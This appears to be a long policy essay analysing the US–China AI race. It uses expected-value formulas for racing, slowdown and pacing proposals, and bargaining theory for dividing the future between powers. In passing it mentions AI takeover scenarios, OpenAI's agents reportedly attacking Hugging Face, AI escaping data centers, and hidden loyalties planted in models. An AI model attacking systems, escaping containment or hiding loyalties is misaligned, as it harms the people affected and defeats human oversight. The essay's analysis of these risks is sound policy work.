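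Even good evidence won't correct a mistaken view of a rival if people explain it away. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks that governments failed to foresee. Whenever reports of an enemy's preparations conflicted with officials' beliefs about its strategy, the officials kept their beliefs. One precaution is to decide beforehand what would count as a reason to change one's mind. An American who thinks China isn't racing could decide now that a state order pooling Alibaba's and DeepSeek's chips would count as one. For someone who thinks China is racing, the reason could be Chinese regulators delaying the country's best model for six months because its developers couldn't show that they controlled it.

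## What the comparison implies for racing and for safety priorities

An American who has formed a view of China's intentions still has to decide how much danger to accept to stay ahead. Hurrying makes a Chinese-controlled future less likely and an AI takeover more likely, so the decision depends on how bad each outcome would be.

### When racing pays

Call the value of the future *U* if one's own side controls it, *R* if the rival does and *M* if a misaligned AI does. Suppose that racing cuts the rival's chance of control by *d* and raises the misaligned AI's chance by *e*. One's own side gains *d* and loses *e*, so the expected value changes by

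(*d* − *e*)*U* − *dR* + *eM* = *d*(*U* − *R*) − *e*(*U* − *M*).

Racing therefore pays only when *d*(*U* − *R*) > *e*(*U* − *M*).

Suppose a future controlled by one's own side has value *U* = 1, one controlled by misaligned AI has value *M* = 0, and one controlled by the rival has value *R*. If racing cuts the rival's chance of control by 20 percentage points, it is justified only if it raises the chance of AI control by no more than 20(1 − *R*) points. Someone who values the rival's future at 0.8 should accept up to 4 points of added AI risk, and someone who values it at 0.1 should accept up to 18. Someone who values it at −0.5 should accept up to 30, even though their own side would then be 10 points less likely to end up in control, because they consider the rival's future worse than one controlled by misaligned AI.

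So two people can agree about all the effects of racing and still differ more than sevenfold in how much risk they think it justifies. Valuing life under a misaligned AI more highly also favors racing. If *M* is 0.3, the three limits rise to about 6, 26 and 43 points.

The formula is about control of the future, which takes more than having the best model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. The best model also doesn't supply the factories, minerals and trained crews that drones need. Suppose that building the best AI gives a country control of the future only a quarter of the time. If a policy makes China 20 points less likely to build it, *d* is then 5 points rather than 20, and the limit at *R* = 0.1 falls from 18 points to 4.5.

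### A rival that could also lose control

A Chinese lead could also end in an AI takeover. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected value of a Chinese lead is (1 − *q*)*R* + *qM* instead of *R*. The cut in China's chance of leading is *d*, and the rise in the chance that an American-built AI takes over is *e*.

| Value of the rival's future (*R*) | Limit on *e* if *q* = 0 | Limit on *e* if *q* = 40% |
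|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 points | 10.4 points |
| 0.1 | 18 points | 18.8 points |
| −0.5 | 30 points | 26 points |

The case for staying ahead gets much stronger for someone who thinks Chinese rule would be tolerable. In the first row, 8 of the 10.4 points replace takeovers that Chinese developers would have caused, so the total risk of a takeover rises by at most 2.4 points. In the last row, the case gets weaker because someone who prefers an AI takeover to Chinese rule has less to fear from Chinese developers losing control of an AI.

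If an American lead carries a risk of 20%, moving 20 points of probability from a Chinese lead to an American one adds 4 points to *e* even if nobody becomes less careful. With *R* at 0.8 and *q* at 40%, haste could add up to 6.4 more points before racing stopped being worthwhile. So if racing raised America's chance of leading from 60% to 80%, the risk under an American lead could rise from 20% to no more than 28%. The lower safety grades of Chinese companies suggest that *q* is somewhat higher than the American figure, but nobody knows either number to within 10 points, and a smaller difference than that can change whether racing is worthwhile.

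### Why a small lead makes the leader careless

The formula treats *e* as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled racers who choose how much risk to run.

Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *h*, where *h* is its "enmity" towards the others. With *U* = 1 and *M* = 0, *h* is 1 − *R*.

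Suppose that both of two teams know the leader is ahead in skill by *L*, and that the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *L*, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − *L* to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *h*). It will therefore overtake if

*s* − *L* > *s*(1 − *h*), which means *s* > *L*/*h*.

A leader that wants to stay in front can't be safer than *L*/*h*, where *L* is its lead and *h* is the skill that complete safety uses up. The table shows this limit, with the lead given as a fraction of *h*.

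| How each side values the other's victory | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.1 | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 33% |

In this model, rivals' fear of each other raises the risk of disaster even when the fear is justified. If the second team thinks the leader's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, it will risk building an unsafe AI to prevent that victory, and the leader will have to take risks too. An American who persuades Chinese developers that American control would be bearable therefore makes everyone safer, whether or not the claim is true.

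Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities or their own. The second finding is a problem for people who want rivals to be open with each other. But the model covers only a single race with no pauses, inspections or treaties, and openness is much more useful where those exist.

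### War and the rival's response

Racing can also cause a war. If a ruinous war is as bad as an AI takeover, each percentage point of added war risk lowers the limit on *e* by one point. With *R* at 0.8 and *q* at 0, a 3-point rise in the chance of war would leave room for only 1 point of AI risk.

Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A large American lead could make China think it had little time left to act.

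Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race can end: someone stops it, one side wins and prevents the others from continuing, the racers destroy each other's ability to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Being first is not enough to win, because the others will soon catch up unless the leader stops them. A government that expects the winner to disarm it has a strong reason to attack first.

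*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race typically assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China's leaders know it, they would have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival. The race would then make war and loss of control more likely, and whoever controlled the winning system could use it to end democracy at home. The formula leaves out the danger of war, but the danger of losing control raises *e* and the danger to democracy lowers *U*. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better by holding back together, provided each can trust the other to do so.

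This argument is weaker if Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, and most of the evidence up to 2026 suggests they don't. They would then have little reason to attack data centers or to race, so the United States could slow down with less fear of losing.

The rival's response matters even without a war. If China matches every American speed-up, *d* is zero and racing is worse than not racing for any positive *e*. If China would move as fast as its chips allow whatever America does, *d* could be large.

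### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known argument for winning the race. He expects superintelligence to be militarily decisive and thinks a dictator who had it might rule forever, so he puts *R* very low. He also wants the United States to have a comfortable lead, because it could use some of that time to get alignment right and still stay ahead of its rival. On his account, a large enough lead allows both a high *d* and a low *e*.

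Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls Chinese leadership in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without adequate precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It recommends stopping chip smuggling and preventing Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

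Slowing a rival is different from speeding up one's own work, because export controls can reduce China's chance of leading without making American engineers cut corners. For such controls, *e* might be zero or even negative. Most objections to racing don't apply to them, though they could still provoke China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control.

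A longer lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it. Anthropic now promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, most of which are American. It also argues that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. If there is no finish line, being a year ahead doesn't give the leader control of the future, and the case for taking large risks to stay ahead is weaker than Anthropic suggests when it writes about the CCP.

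Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, went further in testimony to the House of Representatives, claiming that AI built in democracies will lead to better technology for all of humanity because AI systems reflect the societies that build them (Clark, 2025). This is an argument for a low *R*, and its strength depends on the evidence about how the two countries would treat everyone else.

### What safety rules do to the lead

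Opponents of regulation often object that safety rules would make the United States lose the race to China. Scott Alexander tried to measure the effect in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which he equates to a lead of one to two years.

The bills he discusses would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. Two non-profits that run such tests have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, by his estimate, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would bring the full burden to about 1% of training costs. He guesses that the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. Together, the two rounds would reduce America's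 advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of the advantage in computing power, those rules would shorten it by three to six days. Alexander also cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about twofold. On the same assumption, a lead of one to two years would shrink to between four and seven months. It is therefore odd to oppose safety testing because of China while supporting the chip sales, and Alexander points out that David Sacks has done both.

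Even someone who puts *R* at −0.5 should accept a rule that lowers the risk of an AI takeover and uses up less than a week of the lead. Alexander adds that some rules might lengthen the lead, since the security that stops an AI from escaping a data center also makes it harder for Chinese spies to get in. But his figures are for the modest rules of 2025, and by late 2026 the head of one of the leading companies was asking for much more than those.

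### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. One of them was Dario Amodei, who had earlier told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing down anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic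 governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

He suggests checkpoints rather than a stop to training, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* A model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance. Companies might need an antitrust exemption to coordinate.

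Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the CCP, a limit Bauschard calls the "China clause". Amodei says those projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. In the formula's terms, this means *q* is high and *R* is low.

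Whether the clause follows from the formula depends on the value assigned to a Chinese lead. Suppose that slowing three months past the point where the lead runs out would make China 10 percentage points more likely to lead and an American-built AI 5 points less likely to take over. With *U* = 1 and *M* = 0, the extra slowdown is worth it if a Chinese lead, counting its own AI risk, has a value above 0.5. Only people who value it below that should stop where Amodei does. His contrast between careful Americans and careless Chinese is also hard to reconcile with his own essay, which treats the attack by OpenAI's agents as a failure that any leading company could have had.

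He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead is too short to provide the time he wants, so either the lead must grow or China must slow down. This is presumably why he asks for both tighter chip controls and international coordination.

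Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). That amounts to counting *d* and ignoring *e*. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, which had asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling.

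Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its head proposed that everyone slow down. This is a good reason not to trust a company's own estimates of *d* and *e*, but a much weaker objection to having outsiders check them.

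*America First* suggests that pacing might shorten the American lead less than people fear. If foreign developers of open models depend heavily on what American companies release, slowing those releases would slow them too. The piece concedes that this argument is speculative, but Anthropic also claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by copying the abilities of American models. If both are right, a six-week American delay might shorten the lead by only two or three weeks.

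### The six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

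He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, so this was a far larger sacrifice than the rules Alexander examined would require. It was also a larger sacrifice than the same delay would have been a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. However, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

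Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day of trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei wants Anthropic at the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz replies that they also copy its speed. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a careful company that joins the race may raise *e* by more than its good example lowers it.

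### If nobody could control the winner

Keep The Future Human argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obedient or make it care about people, and that racing rules out the careful work either would require. It concludes that the race will end in catastrophic war or with AI as the winner.

Suppose that *t* is the chance of an AI takeover whoever leads. An own-side lead is worth (1 − *t*)*U* + *tM* and a rival lead is worth (1 − *t*)*R* + *tM*, so the difference between them is

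(1 − *t*)(*U* − *R*).

If *t* is 1, it makes no difference who leads, however terrible the rival is. If *t* is 95%, *R* is 0.1 and racing makes one's own side 20 points more likely to lead, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 point of AI risk. People should then want everyone to stop, whatever they think of the CCP.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control, then forgetting this danger whenever he turns to China and imagining AI as an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei's passage about China considers both what happens if its projects lose control and what happens if they keep it. But Bauschard's question about why Americans should expect to keep control applies to anyone who wants to race, and it matters more than any opinion about Chinese values. As *t* falls from 95% to 20%, the difference between an American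 and a Chinese lead grows sixteenfold.

### Where effort does the most good

The same values can help people choose between kinds of work. Suppose that if no AI takes over, one's own side has a 65% chance of controlling the future, the rival 25%, and a small group that seizes power at home 10%. Suppose also that futures under that group or a misaligned AI are worth 0. The table shows the value of making each bad outcome one percentage point less likely, compared with the value of shifting one percentage point of probability from an empty universe to a future controlled by one's own side.

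| Value of the rival's future (*R*) | One point less AI takeover | One point less chance of a coup | One point less rival control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

By assumption, preventing a coup or a rival's victory leaves one's own side in charge, but preventing an AI takeover leaves the future to whoever owned the AI. That owner may be a rival or a usurper, so preventing a takeover is worth less than 1. At *R* = 0.8, export controls have to reduce the probability of rival control by more than four percentage points to match alignment work that reduces the probability of AI takeover by one point. At *R* = −0.5, a reduction of about a third of a point is enough.

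These figures leave out how hard each percentage point is to gain. If AI takeover is likely and alignment research can reduce the chance by many points, that research can easily be the best choice at any positive *R*. Points may be easiest to gain through work against coups because, as Davidson and his co-authors argue, so few people do it. Altman has named two great risks, loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company, but the 2026 argument over pacing has been almost entirely about loss of control.

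Securing models against theft deserves more attention than it gets in most arguments about racing. It keeps a model away from foreign spies, makes it harder for criminals and plotters to take a copy, and can help contain the model itself. People who disagree completely about *R* can support it for different reasons. They can also support devices that let governments locate advanced chips, which Alexander recommends both for catching smugglers and for verifying compliance with a future pause.

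### Alignment that serves any owner

Much alignment research aims to make AI do what its operator wants, whoever that is. When this research succeeds, it increases the difference between an own-side lead and a rival lead, (1 − *t*)(*U* − *R*). With *R* at 0.1 and an 80% chance of a takeover, the difference is 0.18. If better methods cut the chance to 10%, the difference rises to 0.81. Who owns the AI then matters four and a half times as much, which gives both sides more reason to fight over it.

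Preventing an AI takeover could even make the future worse. Suppose the domestic usurpers, who get 10% of the futures without an AI takeover, are sadists, and a future under them is worth −10. With *R* at 0.1, preventing an AI takeover is worth 0.65 + 0.025 − 1 = −0.325, less than the empty universe the misaligned AI would leave. Few people think a tenth of likely owners are that bad. But the example shows why alignment research is worth more when somebody else is preventing coups, and why the two kinds of work shouldn't simply compete for money.

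AI that refuses to help anyone seize power might stop a domestic coup, but it would do little against a foreign government, which can train its own models to treat its orders as legitimate.

Ownership also matters in deciding whether to share alignment methods with a rival. Amodei hopes that competitors will adopt the safety techniques a company publishes, and Chinese companies can read them too. If China has a 25% chance of leading and American methods would cut *q* by 10 points, sharing them changes the expected value by 0.25 × 0.1 × (*R* − *M*). With *M* at 0, sharing gains 2 points if *R* is 0.8, gains a quarter of a point if *R* is 0.1, and loses more than a point if *R* is −0.5. An American who wants to keep alignment research secret from China must therefore think Chinese rule would be worse than an AI takeover, or fear that the same methods would also help China build more powerful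 systems. The second reason is often a good one, since a technique that makes a model reliable also makes it more useful.

Diplomacy, unlike racing, can lower *e*, and if both sides slow down, the rival's chances need not improve. Anthropic believes talks will go best if the United States has a large lead, and IFP, an American policy institute, likewise pairs measures to build data centers in the United States with joint US–Chinese guidelines on rapid AI progress. Beijing's reply to Amodei shows how hard it is to persuade China to accept such a combination, since the request for cooperation came with a request to cut off China's chips. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but thinks aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely. A government could keep the controls and stop talking about victory, which might reduce the hostility that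 makes both sides careless without worsening *d*.

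## Dividing the future among rival powers by agreement

Export controls and slowdowns affect who is likely to win the race, but the winner still takes everything. The United States and China could instead agree in advance to share the future, regardless of who builds superintelligence first. Each might get half of the resources that AI makes reachable, and the right to use its half as it likes.

Suppose two sides have even odds of winning a contest for all resources, a tenth of those resources would fully satisfy either side, and neither gets any value from what the other does. A contest gives each side a 50% chance of satisfaction, while an equal split satisfies both. If their values are scope-sensitive, half of all resources is worth as much to them as an even chance of getting everything, so they gain from a split only by avoiding any losses the contest would cause. The table includes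 a contest with a 20% chance of ending in a ruinous war or an AI takeover that leaves both sides with nothing.

| Each side's values | Safe contest | Contest with a 20% chance of disaster | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Scope-sensitive | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that self-interested parties should usually favor deals that guarantee everyone a share, even a small one. He thought most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He also suggested that companies could promise early to share any profits above some enormous threshold. Such promises are easiest to make early because nobody yet knows which companies will have to keep them.

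Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, described the less favorable case to Wiblin in February 2026. An agent that values resources linearly is indifferent between $1 million for certain and an even chance of $2 million. If it had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, it would not give up that chance for less than $500 trillion. MacAskill was discussing deals between people and misaligned AI, but the arithmetic is the same for a government.

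Most governments probably have aims that are at least partly satiable, such as safety and prosperity. But an equal split can't satisfy a leader who wants his country to be first, however large the halves are.

### Which splits both sides would accept

Even scope-sensitive rivals can gain a lot from an agreement if the race is dangerous. Suppose that without an agreement the United States has a 60% chance of controlling the future, China 25% and a misaligned AI 15%, and that an agreement would eliminate the risk from AI. Each country values its own control at 1, the other's at 0.1 and the AI's at 0. The expected value of the race is then 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625 for the United States and 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.31 for China.

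If the United States gets a share *s* of the future, the agreement is worth *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) to it and (1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* to China. The United States prefers this to racing if *s* is above 58%, and China prefers it if *s* is below 77%. Any split between those figures would benefit both, but the United States would prefer racing to an equal split. If AI posed no danger and the two countries' odds stayed in the same proportion, no split would benefit both, and they would both be indifferent only at about 71%.

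The bargain also depends on the two sides roughly agreeing on who is ahead. If each believed it had a 60% chance of winning, each would demand a share of at least 58%, and no split could satisfy both.

### Trading across different values

Rivals can do better than an equal split if they want different things. Suppose one side is satisfied by a tenth of all resources, while the other has scope-sensitive values and benefits in proportion to its share. A winner-take-all contest with even odds is worth 0.5 to each. If they instead agree that the first side gets a tenth and the second gets the rest, the outcome is worth 1 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Both sides gain from this agreement even if the contest would have been perfectly safe.

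Rival powers may also disagree about which resources matter. One government might put 80% of its weight on Earth and the nearby stars and 20% on distant galaxies, while the other does the reverse. If they split both regions equally, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling everything. If each takes the region it cares about more, each gets 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of exchange "moral trade" when the parties have different moral views and each thinks the result makes the world better.

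In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether this kind of trade could lead to a very good future even if people never agree about values. People with unusual values could do well, because they might want things that others would give up for little in return. But trade requires several parties with something to offer, so it can't happen if one ruler owns everything.

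Division might also produce more variety. On what MacAskill calls the "saturation view", additional copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. Suppose the value of each kind of life is the square root of the share of resources devoted to it. One civilization that devotes everything to one kind scores 1, and two that each devote half to a different kind score 2 × √0.5 in total, or about 1.41. A single victor could choose to create variety too, but two rivals with different tastes would do so without trying.

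A misaligned AI could also be a party to such a bargain. MacAskill proposes training AI to be risk-averse about resources, so that an AI with only a modest chance of seizing power would prefer a guaranteed payment to attempting it. For example, people could pay it to reveal that it was misaligned. But the AI could not enforce the promise in court, and it might suspect the offer was a test. A country making a deal with a stronger rival would have a similar problem with enforcement.

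### Why a good bargain can fail

War destroys part of what countries fight over, so they could in principle do better by dividing it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they so often don't. One of his answers was that states hide their strength and have reasons to bluff. Another was that a state may not be able to trust its rival to keep a bargain later. Robert Powell developed the second answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which explains how a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war that nobody would want if promises were binding.

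Suppose two countries share one unit of something valuable each year, and that each year counts 0.9 as much as the one before. All the years together are worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + … = 10.

The winner of a war would keep all of it permanently, but each country would lose 0.1 every year, or 1 in total, from the fighting. A country with even odds of winning today can therefore expect 5 − 1 = 4 from going to war now.

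Now suppose its rival is about to acquire a superintelligence that will leave the country powerless. The most the rival can credibly offer is this year's whole unit, worth 1. It can also promise half of every later year's unit, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep that promise. The country gets more from fighting than from accepting the offer, even though an enforceable equal split would give each side 5.

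The country doesn't have to expect total defeat. If its odds in a war will be *p* next year, its rival will then have to offer it only what it could get by fighting, which is 10*p* − 1. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9(10*p* − 1),

which is less than 4 if *p* is below about 43%. A drop from 50% to 42% within a year would be enough to start a war, while a drop to 48% would not, because peace would still be worth up to 4.42. Slower AI progress therefore makes bargains easier to keep, quite apart from the time it gives for safety work.

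In an AI race, "fighting" might mean bombing data centers or rushing to finish an AI before anyone knows whether it is safe. The damage from rushing could include an AI takeover.

Rivals could divide the benefits of a superintelligence even if only one side owned it, because the owner could share what it produces. The owner would have to keep sharing, however. Powell argued that rivals could avoid a war even over an indivisible prize by agreeing to draw lots for it, since a lottery with the same odds as the war would destroy nothing. But the loser would have to accept the result, so this too is a problem of commitment.

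### Catching a cheat

An agreement can hold without trust if each side expects to do worse by cheating. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 5 to a country. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gets everything, which is worth 10. If somebody notices, it gets a war at even odds, which is worth 4. With a chance *c* of detection, cheating is worth 10 − 6*c* on average, which is less than 5 only if *c* is above 83%. Detection must also come early. If the cheating country already has a 90% chance of winning by the time its rival notices, the war is worth 8 to it, so it does better by cheating even when detection is certain.

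These figures are for scope-sensitive values. A country that would be fully satisfied with half of all resources gains nothing by taking the other half, so it would cheat mainly out of fear that its rival was cheating.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that an American–Chinese deal couldn't depend on goodwill, because each side would worry that the other had a secret data center where AI was improving itself. He said inspectors would have to track a very large majority of chips, though not every one, so that any hidden site would be small by comparison.

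If a country hid 5% of its chips, a training run that would take one month on all its chips would take 20 months on the hidden ones. But if better methods tripled what each chip could achieve every year, the hidden chips would be as useful after about 2.7 years as the whole stock had been at the start. Tracking chips would therefore give governments time, after which they would need stricter inspection or another source of security.

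Kokotajlo thinks it is fairly easy to learn where chips are and whether they are on. Telling whether they are training a new AI or only running a finished one needs more research, and doing so without exposing state secrets needs even more. Knowing that chips are only running a finished AI may not be enough, because that AI could spend its time designing a more dangerous successor.

A power that won outright would need monitoring too if it wanted to stay dominant. It would have to make sure that nobody else was secretly building a superintelligence, and it would have to do this in countries that had never consented to inspections.

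### Building the AI together

Governments could also remove the reason to race by building one superintelligence together. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes an AI that would act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The plan was meant partly to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's initial design, since whoever finished it first would get no more influence than anyone else. But a government that expected humanity to reject its ideology after enough thought might still prefer to fight for a guaranteed share of the future.

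Forethought has studied how several countries might run an AI project together, and MacAskill thinks a project run by a coalition of democracies would be safer than one run by the United States alone. Any single democracy could become authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so at once. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 0.03%. A political movement that crossed borders would make that figure much higher. MacAskill also thinks countries that write an AI's constitution together are less likely to produce an AI loyal to a single head of state.

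Adding China would make the project more useful as a settlement but much harder to run. Engineers from each side would have to check that the other side had not planted a secret loyalty in the AI, which nobody can currently detect reliably. If the joint system were misaligned, both countries would lose everything.

If it worked, though, a joint AI could solve the commitment problem better than any written treaty. Both sides could design it to defend the agreed shares. It would keep doing so after one side had become much weaker, but it would preserve the treaty's mistakes just as effectively.

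### Small steps and mutual weakness

Countries that don't trust each other can start with a small agreement. They might share one data center's output, then the revenue from an AI company, and claim space resources only after several years without a violation. Each side then risks little at each stage, and if it cheats it loses all the later ones. This fails if the last stage is worth so much that a country will comply with the earlier ones just to reach it and cheat there.

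The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or other celestial bodies, so the United States and China would have to change the treaty or leave it before they could divide anything beyond Earth.

Mutual vulnerability is the most familiar substitute for trust. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against ballistic missiles, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries can similarly deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project aimed at dominance.

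In the bargaining example, such threats keep each side's odds close to even, so neither has a reason to fight before it is too late. But this peace depends on both sides being vulnerable, and superintelligence could end that. Kokotajlo says each government fears the other's AI might dismantle nuclear deterrence. Deterrence also leaves both sides permanently exposed to accidents, unlike a settlement between friends. It is probably most useful as a temporary arrangement until inspectors or a jointly built AI take over.

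### Borders between the stars

Nobody on Earth could police a border in deep space, because news of a violation would take more than four years to arrive from the nearest star and about 2.5 million years from the Andromeda galaxy. If one side could seize the other's stars before anyone knew, an agreement to divide the galaxies would only delay the contest between them.

Enforcing such an agreement may only require policing the start of expansion. If both sides' spacecraft travel at the same speed, the side that launches a month early reaches every star a month early, so a cheat would gain most by launching first. Launches happen close to home, where inspectors could watch them. Each expedition could also carry AI monitors that both sides had examined. Whether the border held after that might depend on whether star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, which nobody knows.

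Threats would be a danger even if nobody crossed a border. A ruler with half the universe could demand more and promise to create suffering until he got it. At the earlier weighting, where a unit of resources used for torture is worth −100, using 1% of his half for torture would cancel the value of the other half. The side that cared more about suffering would be under more pressure to give in. Moorhouse and MacAskill name such threats as one of the main ways a world of traders could go badly wrong.

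A partner may also torture digital minds inside its own share even if it isn't using them to extract concessions, and enforcing a ban would take the same intensive monitoring as in a self-governing colony. A government that lets foreigners check where its chips are might still refuse to let them see what its subjects run on those chips. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could therefore reasonably prefer that a power they trust win outright, rather than split the future with a power they don't trust.

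### People outside the agreement

An American–Chinese deal would leave out about four fifths of humanity. If each country got half, the average American's share would be about four times the average Chinese person's, because China has about four times as many people as the United States.

In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between themselves in the Treaty of Tordesillas, without consulting the people who lived there. England, France and the Netherlands later ignored the line. If two powers divided the future by treaty today, excluded countries with their own AI projects could also ignore it, so the two powers would have practical as well as moral reasons to include them.

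If a tenth of all resources would satisfy each of the two powers, they could set aside the other 80% for everyone else, including people not yet born. Bostrom proposed as a general principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Sharing would be much harder to accept for scope-sensitive governments, which keep valuing additional resources however much they already have, because every extra galaxy given to a country such as Indonesia would leave one fewer for them.

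Future people have no government to bargain for them, and a division made now would commit them to the negotiators' ideas about who deserves what. MacAskill warns against locking in today's best guess about the ideal future. He prefers a decision-making process that allows experiment and correction, and compares this to the convention that wrote the American Constitution. A treaty could follow his advice by giving each power only a small fixed share and leaving later generations to allocate the rest. The powers would then have to agree on who would guard the undivided part in the meantime, and on what to do if the guard refused to give it up.

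### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The US-China talks on AI that began in September 2026 are not about dividing the future. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in the United States, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The two countries then announced a permanent dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The most visible difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

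Neither text defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He expects these to include an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in wasn't a deliberate attack.

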